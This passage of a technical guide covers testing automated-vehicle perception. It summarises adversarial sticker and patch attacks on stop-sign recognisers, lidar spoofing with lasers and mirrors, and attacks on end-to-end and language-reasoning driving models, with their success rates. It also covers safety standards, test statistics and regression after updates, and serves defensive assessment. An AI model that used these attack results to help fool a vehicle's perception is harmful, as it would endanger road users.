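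Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes in S, and it reduces accuracy on benign inputs to some extent. An assessor should therefore ask for the benign accuracy before and after this training, and test the model against attacks that the developers did not train on.

### Formal verification

Formal verification attempts to prove that no change in S can alter the model's answer for a single image, rather than searching for a change that does. Certified defences rely on such guarantees.

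A very simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results illustrates the idea. Suppose the score for "stop" exceeds the score for every other sign by at least 2.0, and the sizes of the relevant weights in each comparison add up to 150. If no pixel can change by more than 0.01, the lead can shrink by at most 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, so the answer is guaranteed to stay "stop" without testing any attacks. If pixels can change by 0.02, the lead could shrink by 3.0, so there is no guarantee.

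A real network has many layers, and exact calculation quickly requires too much computation. Verification tools can instead calculate a range that is certain to contain each intermediate value, and use these ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer. The ranges tend to become wider than necessary. If the final ranges for "stop" and "speed limit 30" overlap, the result does not show whether a harmful change exists or the ranges were simply too wide.

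In 2021, Dede and colleagues considered verification premature for automated vehicles because it did not scale to large networks. In 2022, Shen and colleagues added that extending certified methods to physical objects and sensor attacks was an open problem. A proof also applies only to the images checked. An assessor could reasonably accept a proof for a small model with a narrow task, but for a large camera model it leaves the most realistic attacks untested.

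### Stop signs in complete vehicles

About three-quarters of the works in the survey tested only the attacked component. Of the works on camera object detection, the most studied target, 7.4% tested complete vehicles, the lowest share of any target. Such tests are rare partly because a research vehicle with the necessary sensors costs around $250,000.

Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform and used it to test three stop-sign attacks on a driving system with detection, tracking, planning and control. They tested 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three lighting conditions and three weather conditions. All three attacks were highly effective against the detector, but two never made the car cross the stop line illegally, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The main reason was that the tracker had already registered the sign before the attack became effective at close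 range, and the system's decision to stop remained in place.

For one of the attacks, the researchers also compared detections in simulation with those in 20 real drives. The average correlation was 0.75, which is high enough to treat the simulation as useful evidence for that attack, but the comparison did not cover the others.

Wang and colleagues then tested the attacks on real cars. Versions of RP2 and SIB, the two attacks that never worked in the simulation, both hid a stop sign from one commercial car in all three runs. In the original papers, RP2 had transferred to other models less than 20% of the time. The same car still recognised speed-limit signs under every attack.

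The researchers tested the cars' memory by showing them a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign. The attacks also failed on the fourth car, which did not retain it, so memory cannot fully explain the failures. A map cannot explain them either, because the signs were placed temporarily on the roof of a car park.

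There are several reasons not to read too much into the 28 combinations that failed:

- The cars drove at 5 mph for safety. They took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with less than three at 25 mph. By the researchers' own formula, this made hiding a sign much harder than it would be at normal speed.
- Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues reply that each run contains many chances to detect the sign, so a few more runs would probably not change the result. Thirty runs would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.
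- A test counted as a success for the attacker if the car failed to display the sign. Nobody measured whether a car braked.
- The attacks were made for other models, and the researchers had to rebuild them because the original code was not public. An attacker who could practise on the same type of car might do better.

Speed had the opposite effect in the simulation, where the one successful attack needed a slow car. This is because the simulated tracker drops a sign after enough missed frames, and a slow car spends longer in the stretch where the attack works. Most of the commercial cars keep a detected sign for longer, so driving slowly only gives them more chances to detect it. A tester who does not know which design a car has should try several speeds.

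### Lidar and combined sensors

Lidar attacks add false points, remove real ones or confuse the software that works out where the car is. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests of attacks on this software using real ground vehicles. The attacks caused errors of more than 4.2 metres in three common positioning methods, more than the width of a typical lane. Such attacks often fail in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, because the real points outweigh the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues varied the false points over time, which made the attack much more successful in these places. They also found that comparing the lidar's result with the car's motion sensors detected both the old and the new attacks. A good result from a 2025 city test would therefore have needed revision a year later, as would a bad result for a car that had since gained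 this defence.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes lidar attacks that use ordinary mirrors instead of a laser to create phantom obstacles or hide real ones. The researchers ran controlled real-world experiments, then examined the effects on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and reported hazardous driving behaviour.

Results from one sensor may not apply to another. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains that newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and mark them so that they can recognise their own reflections. This gives them different weaknesses from the first generation, and researchers have found an attack that removes objects from their view. A test on an older lidar is therefore weak evidence about a car with a newer one, whether the older lidar passed or failed.

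Combining sensors is often a car's main protection, because a sticker that fools the camera does nothing to the radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test with eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, each on one sensor at a time. This is a sensible way to find out which sensor the software relies on most, but it cannot show what happens if someone attacks both. Shen and colleagues list an attack that uses the shape of a single object to fool camera and lidar together. *ATLAS* (2026), a large benchmark based on recorded drives, simulates false and missing lidar points to test detectors that use single frames, several frames, or lidar and camera combined. It measures what the detectors report rather than how a car moves.

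A false lidar reading leads to a crash only if several conditions hold. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces these chains of conditions for many attacks. If an attacker hides an object from the lidar, for example, the lidar has to outweigh the other sensors, the attack has to continue without interruption, and the target has to be close. A tester can use such a chain as a checklist and measure each condition separately to see where a failed attack stopped and how near it came to succeeding.

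### Planners and models that use language

For end-to-end planners, testers look at the planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports attacks on such planners in NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. When a single patch design was used across many scenes, DiffusionDrive left too little time before a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. In the drive examined most closely, the patch never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way, so counting only those two errors would have made the attack look harmless. The test was open-loop, so the figures do not show whether a car would have recovered a moment later.

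Some newer driving models describe the scene and reason about it in words before they choose a path. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two versions of one such model, Alpamayo, in closed-loop simulation. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases for the first version and 48% for the newer one. Attacks that changed the meaning of the reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases for the first version and 40% to 44% for the newer one. Attempts to suppress the reasoning altogether never worked in closed loop. However, the newer version's responses were easier to delay. Delay matters in a moving car, so a tester should measure the model's response time as well as its output.

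These success rates are far higher than those for stop signs in complete vehicles, but the comparison is not quite fair because the simulated cars may lack the trackers, maps and emergency braking found in a car on sale. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) does compare such models with each other on equal terms, by attacking several camera-only systems on the same closed-loop driving task.

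### Do laboratory attacks reach the vehicle's motion?

Researchers disagree about how often attacks on models also affect the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites evidence for both views. In one study, patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could react. In another, attacks that hid an object from the detector more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system.

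The stop-sign results and part of *Dynamic Deception* support the sceptics. In that study's simulator, pedestrians wore patterned shirts designed to make the car detect a stop sign. With one pedestrian, the perception model's output leaned towards "stop sign", but the car did not stop in any of the ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still did not make it stop either.

There is also evidence against the sceptics. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, and Dede and colleagues add that the car behaved unexpectedly. They also describe a Tesla that read a slightly altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph and accelerated well past the limit. In *Dynamic Deception*, the car stopped completely in up to half of the runs when the two pedestrians walked along with it.

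*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on a full chain of perception, tracking, prediction and cruise control. Two simulated cars shared what they saw, and one falsified its data by up to half a metre. The other braked for no reason on 9 of 12 roads, losing an average of 52% of its speed within a second. The attack got past the tracker, which defeats many sticker attacks, but it required a car whose messages the victim accepts. The researchers' proposed defence detected the attack in all 22 runs.

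Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the attacks were designed. Most of the failed attacks were designed to fool a detector in single images, and a tracker or a memory made up for the errors. The successful ones more often lasted over time or supplied false information that nothing else in the system contradicted. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) supports this explanation. It tests three object-hiding attacks on four detectors within a model of the whole driving system, identifies why the attacks fell short, and presents a new one designed with that system in mind.

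The attacker's goal also matters, but how much depends on the car. The simulated car in *Dynamic Deception* ignored brief false stop signs, but a commercial car that stores detected signs might keep a false one in memory until it has driven past it.

Selection probably explains some of the rest, because a paper that presents a new attack will usually show the scenes and the car on which it works. Wang and colleagues instead fixed the methods, signs and cars and reported every combination. Their low overall rate is therefore a better estimate for an attacker who uses published methods on an unfamiliar car, though a poor one for someone who designs an attack for a particular car. Few researchers have tested such tailored attacks on current commercial cars, and most of the recent evidence that attacks carry over comes from simulators.

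A high attack success rate against a model is a reason to test the vehicle, but it does not show that the vehicle is unsafe. If few attacks succeed against the vehicle, that is reassuring mainly when the tester knows which part stopped the others, because a later update could change that part.

### What a usable test report contains

Someone who reads the report a year later should be able to repeat the test and understand what it did not cover. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) argues for a standard protocol for lidar tests with physical objects, because results are otherwise hard to compare. Besides the attacks, their settings and the results with and without them, the report should state:

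- the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, with a hash of the weights, and the type of each sensor
- what the attacker knew, which changes were allowed and whether they were digital, simulated or physical
- how long each search ran and how often it restarted
- whether the developers had trained the model on the same attacks
- the definition of success
- results for each distance, angle, speed and kind of light, with the number of runs, rather than only an average
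- which part of the system stopped an attack that fooled the model
- the conditions and attacks that nobody tested

For closed-loop tests, the report should also separate the kinds of failure. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much of the route the car completes and separately counts collisions, departures from the road, deviations from the route, blocked cars and timeouts. A car that stops for good and a car that steers off the road both fail to finish the route, but steering off the road is usually much more dangerous.

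The number of runs determines how strong a conclusion testers can draw. If an attack fails 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A careful tester would therefore write "the attack did not hide the stop sign in 30 daytime approaches at 50 km/h, so its success rate under these conditions is probably below 10%", rather than that the recogniser is secure.

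## Testing against unexpected situations

A sign recogniser can also fail without being attacked, for example when low sun shines into the camera or mud covers half the sign. Engineers test for such failures by turning the operating conditions into test cases. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) used a stop-sign detector to show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, working for the British Standards Institution. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification from December 2024 for the safety of AI in road vehicles.

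### From operating conditions to test cases

The tester lists the conditions that could affect the component and divides each into a few levels. Hawkins uses a simplified list of six:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
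| Damage | None, minor, severe |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some hardly ever occur, such as strong glare in thick fog, and Hawkins asks for data on every viable one. The data set in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If the images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, too few to include all 43 types. Real collections are far less even, because most driving takes place in ordinary weather past undamaged signs.

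Covering every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with severe damage, requires fewer tests. The table contains 183 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen test cases can include each of them at least once. These tests would probably reveal a detector that fails whenever a damaged sign is wet, but they could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Hawkins therefore also consulted experts about combinations that are hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Testing all pairs plus the experts' combinations is a reasonable compromise.

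The levels need exact definitions. "50% hidden" could mean that snow covers the lower half of the word "STOP" or only the rim of the sign, and one may be much harder to recognise than the other. Without photographs of typical cases, two people may disagree about whether a dent is minor or severe.

Sensor faults need their own list, including dead pixels, a dirty lens, a camera knocked out of position, a frozen picture and frames that arrive late. In Hawkins's example, ordinary code checks each image before the detector sees it and can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or apparently from a damaged camera. Rejecting an image can put the vehicle into a safe state. The tester should check that this code rejects what it should, and that the detector still works on the worst images it lets through.

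Testers can add many of these faults to recorded images. They can also use hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a simulator sends signals to the car's real electronic parts and responds to their output. In their review of test methods, *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023) consider this method particularly useful for safety-critical systems.

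Unfamiliar objects don't fit into a table of levels, because nobody can list everything that might lie on a road. One solution is to leave one kind of object, such as horse-drawn carriages, out of the training data and then test the detector on it. The result gives some idea of how the detector handles other unfamiliar objects. Testers should repeat this with several very different objects, since a detector may detect a carriage because it resembles a cart but still miss a mattress.

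### Finding and filling gaps in the data

Developers label every image with the weather, light, road type and similar details, then count the images for each combination to find out which combinations are missing. Hawkins counted images this way and found too few with heavy rain. The developers then have to record, stage or simulate the missing scenes.

Recording on roads gives developers real sensor data, but they cannot control the weather. If heavy rain and low sun coincide on one drive in 1,000, collecting 300 examples takes about 300,000 drives. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of routes as an optimisation problem, with the aim of covering as many of the missing conditions as possible in as few kilometres as possible. This works best for predictable conditions such as low sun, for which a manufacturer can choose the road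 and the hour. Manufacturers cannot plan routes to find unpredictable obstacles, such as a sofa on the motorway.

Staging works well for rare scenes that are easy to build. Engineers can hang a damaged sign on a test track, spray water and wait for the right sun angle. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues note that test tracks are safe but much simpler than real traffic, and that cost limits how complicated the scenes can be.

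Simulated tests are cheap to repeat and can include scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. Adver-City, a simulated data set that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog. Hawkins filled the gaps in the stop-sign data by altering existing images, using simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain. People then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images for errors.

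If developers use the same formula to simulate fog in both training and testing, a good result may show only that the model has learned to handle fog produced by that formula. Real fog is patchy and scatters headlamp light. At least some of the test images for each important condition should therefore be real, even if only a few are.

A count can also look complete when the images come from the wrong place. The car in the example was meant for British roads, but its images came from Germany. The developers removed signs that Britain does not use, but the data still lacked British signs that do not appear on German roads, and the remaining images still showed streets where traffic drives on the right.

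### What ISO 21448 asks for

A car can behave dangerously even if no part of it is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the specification left something out or a component performs too poorly for its task. The older standard ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448 applies to automation levels 1 to 5 and includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as reading while a driver assistance system steers.

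In the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For example, a stop-sign detector might recognise signs poorly at low contrast, and low sun behind the sign would be the triggering condition. The manufacturer looks for such conditions and judges whether the car's response is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer can improve the system, restrict the function (for example, by switching it off in thick fog) or have the car hand control to the driver.

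ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they are hazardous, and it has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The manufacturer can write a repeatable test for a known scenario, such as a stop sign in low sun. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to test because nobody can specify them in advance, so the manufacturer can only drive or simulate many varied situations, see what goes wrong and estimate the remaining risk. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues consider complete test coverage impossible on open roads.

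### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign detector

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Each manufacturer has to build a safety argument for its own system and support it with evidence. The document sets no general pass mark because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk.

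Among the requirements that Hawkins lists from the specification are:

- Each safety requirement for the AI has a documented origin, such as a requirement on the vehicle or a known weakness.
- The developers analyse their data for gaps that could lead to a violation of the safety requirements, and specify countermeasures.
- Every test case has criteria for passing and failing.
- Testers examine each component alone where possible, and then the integrated system.
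- The developers report any conditions under which the AI does not meet its requirements, so that the designers of the rest of the vehicle can compensate.

In the example, the safety analysis starts from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers use this number and the car's braking distance to derive the requirements for the detector. It must find the stop sign in 95% of the frames where there is one within 80 metres on the car's path. It must also locate signs to within 1.2 metres and rarely report signs that do not exist.

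A detector could meet the 95% requirement by missing one frame in 20 at every stop sign, which would hardly matter. But it could also meet it by recognising 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none, and the car would then miss one stop sign in 20. A manufacturer should therefore also limit the share of signs that the car misses during a whole approach.

The engineers then replace the three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 under all the conditions in the table. Hawkins acknowledges that the engineers have to justify this threshold, because one number combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. A detector that misses too many signs could get the same score as one that reports too many false signs.

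People who had not developed the model created the data for the final test. With artificial haze added, the chosen model kept the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. This is more informative than a single pass or fail because it shows where the detector becomes unreliable. To use the result, the manufacturer still has to translate 0.5 into a visibility in metres that the car can measure. Hawkins also wanted the detector to detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the reported result compares it only with the 0.90 threshold. If the detector is unreliable in the thickest fog included in the operating conditions, the manufacturer could narrow those conditions.

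Setting the target is often harder than running the test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. The paper argues that existing standards do not achieve this division for level 3 systems. A manufacturer can therefore follow the specification carefully and still aim for an error rate that nobody has justified.

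### How far ISO/PAS 8800 covers deliberate attack

ISO/PAS 8800 covers attacks only indirectly. Its scope is dangerous behaviour due to inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Neither the scope nor ISO's table of contents mentions attackers. ISO 21448, one of the two standards it builds on, explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, so its coverage could change.

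Some of the required work is still useful against attackers. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which compares the standards, considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy and robustness testing. A second sensor, for example, helps against both an attacker's sticker and a dirty lens. The specification also calls for evidence that the AI has no unintended functions. A backdoor is an unintended function, so an assessor could reasonably use this requirement to justify a backdoor scan.

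But a manufacturer could test robustness with rain, blur and noise without searching for the most harmful sticker. The same comparison lists the US standard UL 4600 as explicitly including adversarial vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that relies on ISO/PAS 8800 should plan its evasion and poisoning tests separately, through the TARA.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a car correctly handles 3,000 independent approaches to stop signs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

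p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test doesn't prove it. A car that encounters ten stop signs a day and misses 0.1% of them will miss one about every 100 days. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the manufacturer would need three million trials without a failure.

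The calculation also depends on assumptions that driving tests easily violate. The most common mistake is to count frames as trials. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames take only 100 seconds to record, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the frames come from 30 approaches and each approach succeeds or fails as a whole, there are only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Approaches to the same sign on the same afternoon are not fully independent either.

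The trials must also resemble the driving to which the manufacturer applies the result. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 approaches took place in good weather and 100 in heavy rain. The bound for heavy rain alone is about 3%. If a tenth of the car's real driving is in heavy rain, failures in heavy rain alone could bring the overall failure rate to 0.3%, three times the bound the tester calculated.

A model chosen from many candidates can pass a test by luck. If 20 models each fail in 0.1% of cases, each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. The 0.1% bound is therefore valid only if developers choose the model first and then test it on new data. In Hawkins, the developers selected one of many candidate models using internal test data, then tested it on a separate verification set. For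 the same reason, developers who repair a failure cannot rerun the same 3,000 trials and claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

Even a perfect test of this kind cannot bound what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker chooses the situation. Suppose a recogniser misreads one natural image in a million, and one of the causes is a particular pattern of scratches. A random sample of 3,000 images has about a 0.3% chance of including any misread image. An attacker who discovers the pattern can scratch it into a sign, and every passing car may then misread the sign.

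In *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) describe a similar imbalance. A manufacturer has limited time to find weaknesses before production, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the vehicle is in use and need to succeed only once.

### What makes a simulator credible

Three million real approaches would be very expensive, so manufacturers run most of their trials in simulators. Running many simulated trials reduces the statistical uncertainty but cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulated rain is too easy to see through, a million drives in it will give a precise but wrong estimate of how the vehicle performs in real rain.

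Engineers can measure how much a simulator differs from the road by recording real drives, rebuilding the same scenes in the simulator and running the same software on both. They should compare what the software does rather than how realistic the images look. For instance, a car might first detect a stop sign at 60 metres on the road but at 72 metres in the simulator. At 50 km/h, the simulated car would have almost a second longer to react, so it could pass a test that the real car would fail.

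Engineers should compare real and simulated results scene by scene, because an average can hide large differences between scenes. Suppose the software fails in five of 100 real scenes and in five of the 100 simulated copies. The failure rates are identical, but if the failures occur in different scenes, engineers cannot rely on the simulator to identify dangerous situations.

Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between simulated and real detection distances in their stop-sign tests. This is useful but incomplete evidence, because a constant error does not lower the correlation. If the simulated car always detected signs exactly 12 metres too early, the correlation with the real distances would still be perfect. An assessor would therefore also want to know the size and direction of the errors.

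The comparison supports using the simulator only for conditions similar to those in the real drives. Agreement on dry days is little evidence that the simulator reproduces glare, which depends on the lens, the windscreen and how the camera adjusts its exposure. Tests of a planner may need only accurate positions and movements of other vehicles, but tests of a camera model need realistic images. A manufacturer should therefore state what it uses the simulator for, repeat some simulated failures and successes on a test track, and redo the comparison after changing the simulator.

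### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Since no test set includes every situation, developers can add a detector that scores how unlike the training data each input looks and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score may be based on the model's low confidence, disagreement between several models, or how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training images. The annexes of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 included measures against unfamiliar data, calibration of confidence scores and monitoring of the surroundings.

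Such a detector can raise a false alarm on a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a manufacturer should report both error rates for the same threshold.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and then report the false-alarm rate. The public benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan uses this measure on photographs with animals and other unexpected objects on or near roads. A simple score based on the network's own confidence falsely flagged about 72% of the ordinary pixels, while RbA, a method from 2023, falsely flagged about 5%. But the researchers could find the 95% threshold only because they knew which pixels showed unfamiliar objects. A manufacturer has to set its threshold before it knows what its cars will encounter, so its miss rate on the road may be higher.

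A detector that checks ten images per second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms per hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most of the isolated ones, but would also slow the detector's reaction. The car also needs a safe response to alarms, because braking hard for every strange shadow would be dangerous.

A detector for unfamiliar images can raise an alarm when the model has correctly recognised a stop sign in an unusual frame, and it can miss a confident misreading of an ordinary-looking sign. Like many other defences, it also does not reliably protect against attackers who adapt to it. Testers should measure whether the detector reduces dangerous errors by the whole car, as well as how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

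### Two recalls of robotaxi software

In May 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of the software in 1,212 vehicles with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers in 16 low-speed collisions between 2022 and 2024, but nobody was injured. Waymo had already installed improved software across the fleet by the end of 2024.

Earlier tests could probably have found this weakness. A chain across a driveway is an obvious candidate for a list of difficult obstacles because it is thin and the road behind it looks clear. Testers could also have staged this cheaply on a test track, using chains of different thickness, height and colour. Random driving would have been much less efficient, because cars seldom meet a closed chain in their path.

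The other recall, in December 2025, covered 3,067 vehicles and concerned school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In Atlanta that September, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. The company said the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, also reported repeated violations, some after a software update in November.

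A stopped school bus is a known scenario, and Waymo could have staged it before carrying passengers. The difficulty came from the combination of bus, angle and hidden lights, which a test with the bus straight ahead would not have revealed. The reports from Austin after the update also suggest that a repair needs to be tested on new variants of the scene as well as on the cases that prompted it.

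## Reassessing after a model, data or sensor change

A software update can repair one failure and introduce another, so before each release a manufacturer has to decide which tests to repeat. Repeating everything is expensive, and repeating only the test that prompted the update would miss new errors elsewhere. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List everything that differs from the last version that had a full assessment.
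2. Find every earlier result that depended on a changed part, and treat it as expired.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare them case by case.
4. Repeat the expired tests, with attacks made for the new version.
5. Compare the results with limits written down before the tests began.

Comparing with the last fully assessed version, rather than the previous release, prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed.

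### Which results expire

| Change | Results that expire | Results that usually remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Accuracy with and without an attacker, backdoor scans, mathematical guarantees, alarm thresholds | Checks of unchanged training data |
| Training data | Checks of labels, sources and poisoning for new or edited images; independence of the test set; after retraining, everything listed for weights | Checks of images whose hashes still match |
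| Preprocessing, such as cropping or filtering | Accuracy and evasion tests | Data checks |
| Camera or other sensor | Accuracy in each kind of light and weather, physical attacks, comparisons with the simulator, alarm thresholds | Data checks, backdoor scans of the model |
| Compression for the vehicle's chip | Everything measured on the uncompressed model, including response time | Data checks |
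| Surrounding software, such as the tracker or planner | Tests of the whole vehicle, impact ratings | Tests of the model alone |

To trace these dependencies, the manufacturer has to record what each test used: the hash of the weights, the version of the data, the preprocessing code, the camera and its settings, the compressed file and the surrounding software. When one of these changes, the manufacturer can search the records for the affected results.

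If a manufacturer switches to a cheaper camera without changing the recogniser's weights, the hash of the weights still matches, but the recogniser receives images with different noise, colours and sharpness. A sticker that didn't fool the recogniser with the old camera might fool it with the new one, or the reverse. The label audit remains valid because it covered only the training images.

Changes to the software around the recogniser are easy to overlook because the recogniser itself stays the same. If an update makes the tracker discard signs sooner, stickers that failed in the simulation by Shen and colleagues could start to work.

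When a supplier delivers a new version without explaining what it changed, the manufacturer should assume that both the weights and the training data are new. This also gives the supplier a reason to explain future changes.

### Sixty new errors at the same accuracy

Suppose two versions of a sign recogniser each misread 100 of the same 10,000 signs, so both have a benign accuracy of 99%. They have 40 of these errors in common.

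| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,840 | 60 | 9,900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 60 errors but introduces 60 new ones, called negative flips. The negative flip rate is 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%.

McNemar's test, a paired comparison, uses only the 120 signs that one version read correctly and the other did not. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these signs is equally likely to be a repair or a new error. A split at least as uneven as 71 to 49 would then occur by chance about 5% of the time, so a 60 to 60 split gives no reason to think either version is more accurate.

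Testing both versions on the same signs can reveal a decline that the two error rates alone would not. Suppose that, out of 10,000 signs, the old version misreads 100 and the new one misreads 120, with 90 errors in common. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 10,000 signs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. But the paired results show that the new version makes 30 new errors and corrects only 10 old ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Here too, several frames of one approach to a sign count as a single case.

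None of this takes into account which signs the new version misreads. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 are stop signs, the 40 shared errors involve none of them, and the manufacturer weights the other errors by the harm they could do:

| Error | Weight | Repaired | Newly introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbol with no effect on driving | 1 | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong speed limit | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Missed stop sign | 100 | 1 | 15 |
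| Weighted total | | 285 | 1,635 |

The old version missed 1 of 500 stop signs, and the new version misses 15. The manufacturer would have no objection to the update based on accuracy alone, but the weighted totals are a strong reason to hold it back. The versions tie if the errors are weighted equally, but the new one is worse under any weights that make a missed stop sign the most serious of the three errors.

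Weighting can let 100 corrected readings of dashboard symbols offset one missed stop sign, so the manufacturer should also set a separate limit for severe new errors. Someone should also look at all 60 newly misread images, which takes less than an hour and may show what they have in common.

### Research on newly introduced errors

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate. It compared two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network is right in half of those cases, replacing one with the other adds new errors on about 5.2% of images without improving overall accuracy.

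Better models also made new errors. When the researchers doubled the training images per category, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but the new model misread 3.98% of images that the old one had read correctly. When they doubled the number of categories from 500 to 1,000, the new model newly misread 8.05% of images from the original 500 categories. Starting the training from the old model's weights did not prevent new errors. A manufacturer that adds another country's signs to its recogniser should therefore also retest the old signs.

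A sign recogniser with 99% accuracy cannot have a negative flip rate of 5%, because it makes too few errors in total. To compare models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

relative rate = NFR / ( (1 − e_old) · e_new )

Here NFR is the negative flip rate, and e_old and e_new are the two error rates. The 10,000-sign example gives 0.006 / (0.99 × 0.01), or about 61%. In the experiments, most ordinary updates had relative rates between 19% and 42%. At those rates, the new sign recogniser would introduce about 20 to 40 errors instead of 60, which is still a concern if some of them involve stop signs.

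The researchers reduced the problem with focal distillation, which adds a penalty during training when the new model's scores differ from the old model's. The penalty is larger for images that the old model read correctly. In one experiment this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate hardly changed. Averaging the scores of 16 networks lowered it further, to 1.70%, but a car would need about 16 times the computing power.

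Later work applies the same measure, the negative flip rate, to other kinds of change. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) studies active learning, in which developers repeatedly select new examples to label and retrain the model on the larger set. Manufacturers use difficult cases from their fleets in a similar way. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that limits the negative flip rate to zero or a small constant during training. The paper also applies the measure to a model that learns to decline questions it cannot answer, and counts the correct answers lost in the process. The same count would be useful when a manufacturer adds a detector of unfamiliar inputs to a car, because the detector may reject signs that the recogniser used to read correctly.

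### Why attacks have to be made again

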